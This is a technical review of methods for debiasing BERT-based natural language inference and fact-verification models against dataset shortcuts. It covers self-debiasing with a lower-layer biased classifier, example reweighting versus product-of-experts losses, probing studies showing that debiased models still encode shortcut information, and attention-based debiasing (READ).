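In the animal-image experiment by Clark and colleagues, the biased model was a small classifier on an early layer of the main model. The same design suits BERT because it needs no second encoder, hand-built features or list of known shortcuts. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues put a biased classifier on BERT-base's third layer. This classifier adds about half a million parameters, compared with 110 million for the second BERT-base that Utama and colleagues trained.

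### What the lower layers contain

Ghaddar and colleagues argue that BERT's lower layers hold mostly surface information, so a classifier placed there should learn shortcuts and little of the task. They base this on *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019). For each layer of a pretrained BERT-base, Jawahar and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict a property of a sentence from the CLS vector. High accuracy means that the layer encodes the property.

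| Property to predict | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | 96.2% | 80.1% | 69.5% |
| Which words it contains | 66.5% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Its main grammatical parts, in order | 71.5% | 83.1% | 76.5% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 64.9% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 59.3% | 78.7% | 74.9% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last two rows. Layer 3 therefore encodes word identity much better than word order. This fits the overlap shortcut, because a classifier that can barely tell "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor" will tend to treat them as equivalent.

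Ghaddar and colleagues describe the lower layers as encoding lexical and syntactic information, but Jawahar and colleagues place syntax mainly in the middle layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports wide agreement on the middle layers. However, *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that short phrases such as subjects and objects tend to emerge in lower layers than the structure of the whole sentence. The order also holds only on average. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that BERT sometimes uses high-level information to settle low-level questions, so no layer cleanly separates shortcuts from the task.

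These studies examined BERT before fine-tuning, and training can change what a layer encodes. *CascadeBERT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cut BERT-base down to its first few layers and fine-tuned them. The model scored 74.8% on MNLI with three layers, 75.8% with four and 79.9% with six, against 84.6% with all twelve. Three layers trained for the task can therefore learn a good deal more than TinyBERT, the weak learner used by Sanh and colleagues, which reached 67%.

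The main model may also process a shortcut far above the layer where the cue first appears. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 on film reviews in which certain actors' names predicted the label. They replaced activations one component at a time to see which components carried the effect of the name. The effect ran from the first layer, at the position of the name, to a few attention heads in the last two layers. This path accounted for 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews that contained the name linked to negative ones. The result is compatible with placing the biased classifier on a lower layer, because a classifier there could probably have read the name too. It suggests that the lower layers are a good place to detect a shortcut, but that the model acts on it higher up.

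### The method step by step

For each training example, the method of Ghaddar and colleagues works as follows:

1. BERT's first three layers produce a vector *h*ᵢ for every token *i*.
2. A small network gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights *a*ᵢ that sum to 1.
3. The biased classifier averages the token vectors using these weights and predicts the label from the result. This is *attention pooling*.
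4. Before the fourth layer, the method adds random noise to each token's vector, in proportion to the token's attention weight: *h*ᵢ becomes *h*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *z*ᵢ is Gaussian noise with mean zero.
5. The remaining nine layers and the main classifier make the main prediction.
6. Each model learns from its own cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight that depends on the other model's prediction.

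The noise in step 4 makes the tokens that the biased classifier relies on less dependable for the layers above. In a pair of 30 tokens, the average attention weight is 1/30. If the biased classifier gives "not" a weight of 0.6, that token gets noise 18 times as large as the average. The method can't distinguish between "not" as a shortcut and "not" as real evidence, so it disturbs both uses. There is no noise at test time.

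With *b*ₜ and *m*ₜ again standing for the probabilities that the biased and main models give to the correct label, the losses in step 6 are:

*L*(main) = −*w*(main) · log *m*ₜ, where *w*(main) = 1 − *b*ₜ if *b*ₜ > 0.8, and 1 otherwise

*L*(biased) = −*w*(biased) · log *b*ₜ, where *w*(biased) = *m*ₜ if *m*ₜ < 0.5, and 1 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.8, an example keeps its full weight unless the biased classifier is confident and right. The weight drops sharply at the threshold, from 1 at *b*ₜ = 0.80 to 0.19 at *b*ₜ = 0.81.

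The weight on the biased loss limits how much the biased classifier learns from examples that the main model still finds hard. According to the formula, it also makes the biased classifier more confident in its shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut is right in 80% of the examples that contain it, and the main model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 on the exceptions. Those exceptions then get a tenth of their full weight in the biased loss, and the biased classifier's optimal confidence in the shortcut rises from 80%, which is not above the threshold, to about 98%. As the main model learns to handle hard examples during training, they return to full weight and the biased classifier learns more from them.

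In the paper, the main loss trains only BERT and the main classifier, and the biased loss trains only the small network on top of layer 3. The two gates described earlier are both closed, as in the method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

### Why this is not a product of experts

This method is a form of example reweighting, which Ghaddar and colleagues list separately from product of experts (PoE). It never multiplies the two predictions or computes an ensemble prediction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite it as the source of "the one-stage PoE framework" on which they build, though their list of baselines correctly describes it as reweighting examples and adding noise. Their own loss does multiply predictions. Mathew also uses the term PoE loosely, as noted earlier.

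Reweighting and the product train the main model differently. Suppose there are two labels, and the main model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 while the biased classifier gives it 0.9. Under reweighting, the example's weight is 0.1, so the gradient on the main model's logit for the correct label has a size of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Under the product, the ensemble gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the gradient has a size of 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. The table makes the same comparison for other biased predictions.

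| Biased probability of the correct label | Ordinary training | Ghaddar and colleagues | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The reweighting method changes only the first row, so it makes no adjustment even when the shortcut prediction is moderately confident. Its results are therefore evidence about placing the biased classifier on lower layers and training the two models jointly, but not about multiplying their predictions.

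### Results and ablations

Ghaddar and colleagues trained BERT-base on three datasets and averaged the results over six runs. They removed the noise and each of the two weights, one at a time. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the challenge set.

| Version | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 55.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
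| Full method | 83.2 / 71.2 | 86.9 / 63.8 | 90.2 / 46.5 |
| Without noise | 83.7 / 68.6 | 85.5 / 61.6 | 90.4 / 42.4 |
| Without weights on the main loss | 84.0 / 62.8 | 85.1 / 57.4 | 91.0 / 36.7 |
| Without weights on the biased loss | 81.5 / 64.6 | 83.9 / 60.3 | 89.3 / 39.7 |

The full method gained between 8.7 and 13 points on the challenge sets. It lost about a point each on MNLI and QQP and gained about one on FEVER. On HANS, it scored higher than the two-stage product of 2019 (67.9%), but on FEVER-Symmetric it scored lower than the one-stage product of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (66.3%). On PAWS, even after gaining 13 points, the model scored well below the 69% it would get by labeling every pair a non-paraphrase.

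The baseline scores on MNLI, HANS and FEVER are identical to those of Sanh and colleagues, so they may not come from new runs. This matters because ordinary BERT's score on HANS varies a lot between studies, and is only 52.4% in *UNMASK* (2026), for example. The version without weights on the main loss is a safer comparison, since it presumably shares the rest of the training setup. Against that version, the full method gained 8.4 points on HANS, 6.4 on FEVER-Symmetric and 9.8 on PAWS.

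Most of the gain comes from the weights on the main loss. Noise alone added only 0.4 points on HANS, less than the standard deviation of 1.1, although Ghaddar and colleagues put its benefit at two to three points on the challenge sets. Noise helped more when combined with the weights, adding 2.6 points on HANS, 2.2 on FEVER-Symmetric and 4.1 on PAWS. The gain on PAWS is the least certain, because both versions varied by more than two points between runs.

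HANS scores for the full method had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, although Ghaddar and colleagues also mention high variance between runs, as earlier studies had found. They don't report scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS separately, so we can't tell how much the main model over-corrects.

### When the biased classifier learns too much

Removing the weights from the biased loss lowered in-distribution and challenge-set accuracy on all three tasks. To find out why, Ghaddar and colleagues measured the biased classifier's accuracy on the training data and how often it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8.

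| Training data | Accuracy, with weights | Accuracy, without | Confident and right, with weights | Confident and right, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 67.9% | 69.7% | 18% | 23% |
| FEVER | 70.8% | 85.7% | 16% | 28% |
| QQP | 87.6% | 92.9% | 30% | 44% |

An example loses at least 80% of its weight when the biased classifier predicts its label confidently and correctly. On FEVER, the training set therefore loses at least 22% of its total weight if the biased loss is unweighted, compared with 13% if it is weighted.

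The greater problem is that examples with no obvious shortcut can also lose weight. One such pair from the MNLI development set consists of "What changed?" and "What was unique?", and its correct label is neutral. The biased classifier gave that label a probability of 0.92 without weights on its loss and 0.10 with them. If a training example like this one loses most of its weight, the main model has less chance to learn from it.

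The weights can also cause the main model to disregard legitimate evidence that it needs. Suppose some evidence makes entailment 95% certain in a two-label task, and the biased classifier has learned to recognise it. Entailed examples with this evidence then have a weight of 0.05, while the rare exceptions keep a weight of 1. This makes the two labels almost equally common in the weighted data, so a main model using only this evidence would give entailment a probability of about 49%.

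Changes in the biased classifier's overall accuracy don't predict this damage well. On MNLI, removing the weights raised its accuracy by less than two points, yet the main model lost 6.6 points on HANS. On FEVER, its accuracy rose by 15 points, but the main model lost only 3.5 points on FEVER-Symmetric. The share of confident correct predictions rose on all three datasets, but the size of the increase doesn't predict the main model's loss either.

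### A negative result with BERT's lower layers

Clark and colleagues had already tried BERT's layer 3 and layer 6 as the basis of the lower-capacity model in their mixed capacity ensemble. They report that neither gave positive results on MNLI, though they list no scores. They suggest this is because even BERT's lower layers have a lot of representational power.

The classifier's depth also mattered in their image network, ResNet-18, which processes an image in a series of residual blocks. Placing the classifier after the first block improved accuracy on photographs with misleading backgrounds. The improvement was slightly smaller after the second block, and the results were negative after the third. Even the classifier on the first block was fairly strong, reaching about 81% on ordinary images when trained alone, compared with about 91% for the full network. In the extreme case, described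 in the previous section, the two models had equal capacity and the results were often worse than with ordinary training.

These results suggest that a biased classifier can sit too high in the network, but they don't explain why layer 3 of 12 was too high in BERT. In the visual question answering experiment, where sharing layers worked, the lower-capacity model received separate representations of the question and the image from the middle of the main model and had to combine them with its own small network. In BERT, information passes between the premise and hypothesis from the first layer, so a classifier on layer 3 already receives the result of comparing them.

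### Why the two studies disagree

The noise is unlikely to be the explanation. In Ghaddar and colleagues' experiments, BERT still scored 68.6% on HANS without it, about six points higher than with ordinary training.

The weights on the biased loss probably explain part of the disagreement. Clark and colleagues had no such weights, so their lower-capacity model could learn from hard examples at full weight throughout training. When Ghaddar and colleagues removed their weights, the main model gained 2.2 points on HANS over ordinary BERT but lost 3.0 on MNLI, which another researcher might well not consider a positive result.

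The studies also differ in which losses update the shared layers. In the mixed capacity method, both losses can update them, and the results of Li and colleagues show how much of MNLI three layers can learn when the loss trains them. Ghaddar and colleagues did not let the biased loss update BERT, which may have kept their classifier weak, and they did not test what happens when it does. Letting the biased loss update the shared layers can't be a sufficient explanation, however, since Clark and colleagues used the same design successfully in the image and visual question answering experiments.

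The choice between a product and reweighting could also matter. Reweighting never gives an example more influence than ordinary training does, whereas a product can, so a biased classifier that is too strong should do less harm with reweighting. Neither study compares the two losses on the same lower-layer classifier. Wang and colleagues combined a product with BERT's lower layers and reached 73.1% on HANS, but they also corrected attention, so their result doesn't isolate the product's effect.

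It is also unclear how much the 0.8 threshold helps. Ghaddar and colleagues tried values from 0.7 to 0.9 and found that those of at least 0.8 worked about equally well. But their ablation removed the weights on the main loss entirely, not just the threshold, so we don't know how plain weights of 1 − *b*ₜ would perform with this classifier.

Finally, the studies tuned and evaluated their models differently. Clark and colleagues tuned on an MNLI hard set and reused those settings for HANS. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned on the challenge sets they reported, including HANS, and did not test on a hard set. A classifier on layer 3 might capture word overlap well but cues in the hypothesis badly, in which case the two studies would disagree even if they used identical methods.

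### Choosing a layer and what to monitor

Layers 3 and 4 are the best-supported choice for BERT-base. Ghaddar and colleagues tried layers 2 to 5 and found that layers 3 and 4 worked about equally well, as long as the other settings were suitable. They used the same settings for all three tasks to limit the advantage of tuning on the test sets, but a developer without challenge data would not have found those settings this way.

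The data used for this choice can determine which feature the main model keeps. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attached a small classifier to an intermediate layer of an image network, blocked its gradient from the main network, and periodically changed the lower layers so that the classifier could no longer predict the label. In one experiment, the digit and its colour both predicted the label perfectly in training. The network scored 99.5% on images with random colours when the researchers chose the settings on such images, but only 52.4%, close to guessing, when they chose them on images with random digits. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that a simple feature can be the right one to use, so a feature that appears early in a network isn't necessarily a shortcut.

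The right layer may also differ between models and tasks. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined classifiers on the 24 layers of BERT-large for a two-label task that pairs questions with sentences. On the first three layers, the probability of the correct label mostly stayed around 0.5. With such a biased classifier, few examples would pass the 0.8 threshold, and the method of Ghaddar and colleagues would differ little from ordinary training. The classifier on the fourth layer gave the wrong label a probability above 0.7 for about 12% of the examples. Product-of-experts training would give these confident errors extra influence.

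A developer can run a similar check before any debiasing by fine-tuning the main model normally with a small classifier on each of several lower layers, and blocking the classifiers' gradients from reaching the main model. Layers whose classifiers are almost never confident are too low to be useful. Of the remaining layers, the lowest one whose classifier responds to a known cue, such as "not" in the hypothesis, is a sensible starting point. This rule of thumb follows from the evidence above, but the studies discussed here have not tested it.

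During one-stage training, the developer should track how often the biased classifier is confident and right, and how often it is confident and wrong. If it is rarely confident, the main model is learning almost as it would in ordinary training. If its share of confident correct answers keeps growing while the main model's in-distribution accuracy falls, the biased classifier is probably learning the task. In the experiments of Ghaddar and colleagues, the successful versions were confident and right on 16% to 30% of the training data, but three datasets are too few to make that range a target.

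It also helps to read some of the down-weighted examples, since the main model may already solve them properly. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021), mentioned earlier, raises this concern.

Even with challenge data, a single run is not enough to compare layers. *UNMASK* trained BERT with a product of experts three times and measured accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs for each version of the overlap shortcut. On the pairs that test general word overlap, mean accuracy was 54.3% (standard deviation 18.9 points), although the overall HANS score varied by only 4.1 points. Variation as large as 18.9 points could easily hide a difference between two neighbouring layers.

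## How shared layers keep shortcut information

A biased classifier on BERT's third layer and a main classifier on its twelfth both depend on the first three layers. Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness of one-stage training. They argue that the product corrects the predictions but "preserves biases in shared layers", though they don't test this claim separately.

### The argument in four premises

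1. Where the biased loss reaches the shared layers, it trains them to encode the shortcut.
2. The product changes only the final prediction.
3. When the shortcut works, the main model's gradient is small. A small gradient stops further learning but erases nothing.
4. The upper layers can read whatever the lower layers encode.

To see what each premise contributes, suppose that one number *s* in the output of the shared layers records word overlap. The biased classifier adds *a* · *s* to its logit for entailment, and the rest of the main model adds *w* · *s* to its own. Let *y* be 1 for an entailed pair and 0 otherwise, and let *b* and *e* be the biased and ensemble probabilities of entailment. If the ensemble loss does not pass through the biased classifier, the gradients on *s* are:

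biased loss: *a* · (*b* − *y*)

ensemble loss: *w* · (*e* − *y*)

When *a* is positive, the first gradient raises *s* on entailed pairs and lowers it on the others. Most MNLI pairs with complete overlap are entailed, so the biased loss makes *s* a clearer signal of overlap (premise 1).

The second gradient shows why product-of-experts training need not erase that signal. Once the main model ignores overlap, *w* is zero, so the gradient on *s* is also zero, however wrong the ensemble is. Premise 3 gives a weaker reason, because gradients are small only where the shortcut works. Where it fails, *e* − *y* can be close to 1, but training can correct those errors by shrinking *w* without changing *s*. Premise 2 holds because the ensemble loss depends only on predictions, so two networks with the same predictions have the same loss, whatever their lower layers encode.

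Premise 4 is plausible for BERT because each layer adds its result to its input, so information usually reaches later layers unless one of them cancels it. However, the main model doesn't have to use all the information available to it. If *w* is zero, *s* has no effect on the main prediction even though it is fully available. The four premises therefore show that the shortcut can remain available to the main model, but not that the main model relies on it.

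### What a stop-gradient changes

Karimi Mahabadi et al. and Ghaddar et al. stop the gradient of the biased loss from reaching the shared layers. Premise 1 then fails, but the other three still hold. Tiwari and Shenoy's reason for blocking this gradient is that the small classifier must then use existing features and can't "create or reinforce" them.

A stop-gradient removes one source of shortcut information, but the shared layers can still encode the shortcut because of two others. BERT's lower layers already identify words after pretraining, and early in one-stage training the ensemble loss works much like ordinary fine-tuning, so it also trains them on the shortcut.

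In Wang and colleagues' design, the biased loss reaches the shared layers, so all four premises apply. If the ensemble loss can also pass through the biased classifier, as in the mixed capacity ensemble, it has a second route to *s* and can strengthen the signal even when *w* is zero.

### Measuring how easily a shortcut can be read

A small classifier trained on a network's frozen vectors, like those of Jawahar and colleagues, is called a *probe*. Its accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with enough data can learn an arbitrary mapping by itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) report that a probe on the lowest layer of ELMo, an older pretrained language model, predicted parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy. When each word was given a randomly chosen tag instead, accuracy rose to 96.3%.

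Voita and Titov therefore measure the *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Their *online code* works as follows:

1. Send a small first block of labels at full cost, which is log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
2. Train the probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to encode the next, larger block. A label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives it.
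4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels are sent.

The total code length is small if the probe becomes accurate after only a few examples. In the ELMo experiment, the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones took 302, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags. *Compression* is the number of bits needed to send every label when all labels are treated as equally likely, divided by the number of bits in the online code. With two labels, an average of a quarter of a bit per label gives a compression of 4, and vectors that contain nothing useful give about 1.

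### Debiased models encode more of the shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov applied this measure to BERT models trained on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. Their linear probe predicted from the main model's CLS vector whether an example had a shortcut feature. They tested for two HANS shortcuts, *overlap* and *subsequence*, and for *negation*, where the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words.

Half the examples in each probing dataset had the feature. The table gives the compression for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. Confidence regularisation is the loss mentioned earlier that softens the training targets.

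| Training | Biased model | Overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Product, two-stage | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Product, one-stage | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Product, one-stage | overlap features | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss, two-stage | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Focal loss, one-stage | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 4.7 |
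| Focal loss, one-stage | overlap features | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Focal loss, two-stage | BERT, few examples | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT, few examples | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning already makes both features much easier to extract, and every debiasing method raises compression further. The smallest increase, from 3.2 to 3.6, is uncertain because the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.3. The overlap probe's accuracy rises only from 88.8% to between 90.9% and 93.6%, so compression separates the models more clearly than accuracy does. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the three tests and also found higher probe accuracy after reweighting, product-of-experts training and confidence regularisation than after ordinary fine-tuning.

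The absolute compression scores look too high. The overlap probe reached only 59.7% accuracy on the network with random weights, so a compression close to 1 would be more plausible than 1.4. Mixed units could explain the difference. If the full code length is in bits and the probe's code length uses natural logarithms, every score is too high by a factor of 1.44, though the order of the models would stay the same.

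*Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe can also succeed by using information that only correlates with the property. Most pairs with complete overlap are entailments, so the probe might infer overlap from the label that BERT is about to predict. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this by probing examples of one label at a time and found the same trends. The debiased models' predictions should also correlate less with overlap, which would make them less useful to the probe.

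### Does more robustness mean more extractable bias?

Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated each debiased model's compression with its gain over ordinary BERT on a relevant challenge set. A positive correlation means the more robust models contained more extractable bias.

| Feature | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 0.36 | – |
| Subsequence | 0.67 | 0.63 | – |

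Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models. For samples that small, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.71 to 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none quite does. The seven tests are also not independent, because they reuse the same methods. The evidence that debiased models encode more bias than ordinary ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that extractability rises with robustness.

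For negation on MNLI, the negative case, all seven debiased models still had higher compression than ordinary BERT (2.60 to 2.85, against 2.42). But the model with the highest compression, trained with confidence regularisation, scored 76.6% on the hard set, about the same as ordinary BERT. A model trained with the focal loss and a hypothesis-only biased model had lower compression (2.66) but a higher score (77.8%). A debiasing method can therefore make a shortcut easier to extract without making the model more robust.

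On SNLI, by contrast, overlap compression fell from 4.6 for ordinary BERT to 4.2 with confidence regularisation and 4.1 with the two-stage focal loss using TinyBERT. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that test overlap rose from 48.4% to 62.0% and 55.7%, respectively. The differences in compression are about the size of the variation between runs, but the results show that a model can become more robust without encoding clearly more of the shortcut.

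The most direct evidence on the effect of debiasing strength comes from Mendelson and Belinkov, who changed only the focal loss's exponent γ. As they raised it from 1 to 4, compression for overlap and subsequence rose. They did not run a similar experiment for product of experts.

A general improvement in the vectors, which would make every kind of information easier to extract, explains little of the effect. Mendelson and Belinkov tested nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. The debiased models' average compression was slightly higher than ordinary BERT's on all nine. Excluding sentence length, where ordinary BERT's score was very unstable, the increases ranged from about 1% to 7%, mostly within the variation between runs. For overlap on MNLI, the average increase was about a third.

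### Why separate biased models have the same effect

TinyBERT shares no layers with the main model and was also frozen in the two-stage experiments. Only the main model's loss could change BERT, so premise 1 did not apply. Overlap and subsequence still became more extractable on MNLI, and negation became more extractable on all three datasets. Sharing layers therefore can't be the only cause of this increase.

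The difference between one-stage and two-stage training with TinyBERT isn't consistent either. One-stage training left overlap more extractable in three of four comparisons but negation less extractable in all six. Many of the differences are small. None of the biased models was a classifier on BERT's lower layers, so the experiments don't measure the effect of sharing those layers.

The product itself may require the main model to represent the shortcut. Taking logarithms of the optimum derived earlier gives the main model's best logit for label *k*, up to a constant that is the same for every label:

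*v*ₖ = log *p*(*k* | *x*) − log *b*ₖ

If the independence assumption holds, the shortcut's contributions to the two terms cancel, and the main model can ignore the shortcut. If the assumption fails, as in the *Dependent* experiment of Clark and colleagues, the contributions don't fully cancel, and the main model has to detect the shortcut to offset what remains.

For the debiased focal loss, the corresponding optimum is

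*v*ₖ = log *p*(*k* | *x*) + γ · log(1 − *b*ₖ)

Here the correction grows with γ, which would explain why a larger γ made overlap easier to extract. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The main model may also need the same information for a legitimate purpose. To see that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", a model has to match the words of the two sentences and then notice that their roles differ. Better matching would make word overlap easier to read. Mendelson and Belinkov make a similar point about negation, which a model must represent to understand the sentence. A model with high compression may therefore be using the shortcut, predicting against it, or comparing the sentences properly.

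### Encoding a shortcut and using it

To find out which of these a model is doing, researchers have to change something and observe the predictions. In *amnesic probing*, they remove the directions that a probe uses to read a property from the vectors, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. In the original study, cited in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not track a property's importance to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that probes could read the count from some last-layer vectors that no longer affected the answer. Replacing vectors in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

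A text classifier can learn to rely less on a shortcut even when its encoder keeps all the shortcut information. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors. They created three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets, which contained book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. The shortcut was stronger in one part of the training data than in the other, and an extra penalty favoured a classifier that worked equally well on both. When the shortcut was misleading at test time, this classifier beat an ordinary one in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

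In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained BERT normally on MNLI, then replaced its classification head with one trained on held-out examples in which negation no longer predicted the label. They grouped the test pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, while mean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%. The normally trained BERT had therefore learned useful task features alongside the shortcut, but its original head had given the shortcut too much weight.

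In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether robust training produces better features. They compared ordinary training with methods that give rare groups more weight or minimise the loss on the worst group. After they retrained the last layer of every model, the robust methods were at most one or two points ahead on any dataset, including MNLI. Most of the original gains had come from how the last layer weighted the features. They did not test product-of-experts training, but if the same is true there, a main model could become much more robust while its encoder kept the shortcut information.

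Retraining the head does not always help. In *UNMASK*, it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without improving robustness, whereas product-of-experts training raised the HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%. One possible explanation is that a new head can't undo the overlap shortcut in BERT. Another is that the balanced examples in *UNMASK* came from the training set, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples work much better for retraining the head.

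*UNMASK* also tried erasing the directions that carried the shortcut cues. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI, which suggests that the same directions carried information the model needed for the task. Some of the loss may also have occurred no matter which directions were erased. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control for this, in which researchers remove an equal number of random directions.

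Editing the text is a more direct test of whether a classifier uses a cue than probing its vectors. *UNMASK* had a language model remove a cue from a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measured the change in the classifier's prediction. Removing the cue lowered the probability of the associated label for nine of ten cues in BERT and six of ten in RoBERTa. Removing one of the strongest cues in the data, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, did not lower it in either model. The test could also reveal over-correction in a debiased model, because removing a cue that the model predicts against should raise the probability of the associated label.

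### Changing the lower layers

Some experiments suggest that a shortcut in the lower layers can harm what the upper layers learn. Tiwari and Shenoy trained an image network on pictures that each combined a digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label perfectly. After ordinary training, a probe could partly identify the photograph's class from the lower layers but did much less well from the upper ones. Erasing the digit's features from the lower layers made the photograph easier to identify from the upper layers. On a dataset of human activities where the background predicted the activity in every training image, their method raised accuracy from 35.3% to 65.8%.

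Retraining the last layer may not be enough to recover the harder feature when the shortcut is always right in the training data. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) combined digits with photographs and used the digit as a perfect shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well below the 87.8% of a network trained without the shortcut. When the shortcut in similar images was right 95% or 99% of the time, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the harder feature almost fully from the last layer. The shortcuts in MNLI have exceptions, so main models trained on it are probably closer to this second case.

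The evidence from BERT is less direct. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) deleted some of the weights of a BERT model already fine-tuned on MNLI, without changing the others. They chose which weights to delete with a debiased focal loss, using either TinyBERT or a BERT trained on few examples as the biased model. HANS accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.9% and 68.7% with these two biased models, compared with 64.2% when they chose the weights with ordinary cross-entropy. The method deleted more weights in the early layers than in the later ones, and more in attention than elsewhere. This may show where BERT processes the shortcut, but Meissner and colleagues point out that the last layers are more specific to the task, so deleting weights there may reduce accuracy more.

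Eshuijs and colleagues reduced a model's use of a shortcut, an actor's name in film reviews, by switching off the attention heads that carried the name's effect. The name remained in the text and in the layers below those heads. A shared layer can therefore keep information about a shortcut that the finished model hardly uses.

None of these experiments used a product with shared layers. A direct test would train two models with the same biased classifier on BERT's third layer, letting the classifier's loss update the shared layers in one and blocking it with a stop-gradient in the other. Probes on layer 3 and on the final CLS vector would measure how much overlap information each model encodes. Removing that information and retesting on HANS would show whether the main model depends on it. If the two models encoded different amounts but the removal affected both in the same way, the extra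 information would be harmless.

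## Correcting attention as well as predictions

Wang and colleagues add a second correction, which acts on attention inside the shared layers. Their method, *residual attention debiasing* (READ), keeps the one-stage product to correct the final prediction but gives each model its own attention in these layers. They argue that a training signal from the logits loses information on its way down and gives the lower layers little guidance. They also trace several shortcuts to attention. For example, too much attention between the two sentences may lead to the overlap shortcut, and too little may lead to the hypothesis-only shortcut.

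### Two attention distributions in each shared layer

In every shared layer, READ has two sets of query and key weights, one for each model, but only one set of value weights. The models can therefore attend to different tokens, but each token contributes the same content. The models also share the rest of the layer. For each training batch, the method works as follows:

1. In the *biased pass*, every shared layer uses the biased attention. A separate classification head then makes the biased prediction.
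2. In the *main pass*, every shared layer computes both attention distributions from the same input vectors and mixes them: *A*(mixed) = (1 − α) · *A*(main) + α · *A*(biased), with α = 0.1. The upper layers and the main head then make the main prediction.
3. The two predictions enter the one-stage loss described earlier, with λ = 1.
4. Two stop-gradients keep the ensemble loss from changing the biased prediction in step 3 and the biased attention in step 2.

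At test time, the developer discards the biased head and the biased query and key weights, and the shared layers use only the main attention.

The stop-gradients protect only the separate parts of the biased model. Both losses still train the value weights and everything else that the two models share, so the ensemble loss can change the biased model indirectly.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many layers the two models share in their main experiments, but the 5.3 million added parameters they report are consistent with four. In BERT-base, one set of query and key weights has about 1.18 million parameters, and a head like the one in their diagram has about 0.59 million, so four sets and one head would add about 5.3 million.

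The two distributions need the same inputs and values because otherwise they would weight different content, and mixing them would make little sense. *Differential Transformer* (2024) has a similar structure, with two query-key pairs and one set of values, but it subtracts one attention distribution from the other to cancel noise. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) explains that sharing values lets the two distributions weight the same content differently instead of learning separate features. Both models keep the subtraction after training, whereas READ drops its biased attention.

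The inputs are the same only within one pass. The biased and main passes use different attention, so their vectors differ after the first shared layer. From the second layer on, the biased query and key weights therefore receive different vectors in the main pass from those the biased loss trained them on. Wang and colleagues don't test whether these weights still pick out the shortcut in the main pass.

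### A three-token example

Suppose the CLS token divides its attention among three words of a HANS pair, "doctor", "actor" and "by". The biased attention is mostly on words that both sentences contain, with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the main attention is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The mixed attention is (0.42, 0.30, 0.28).

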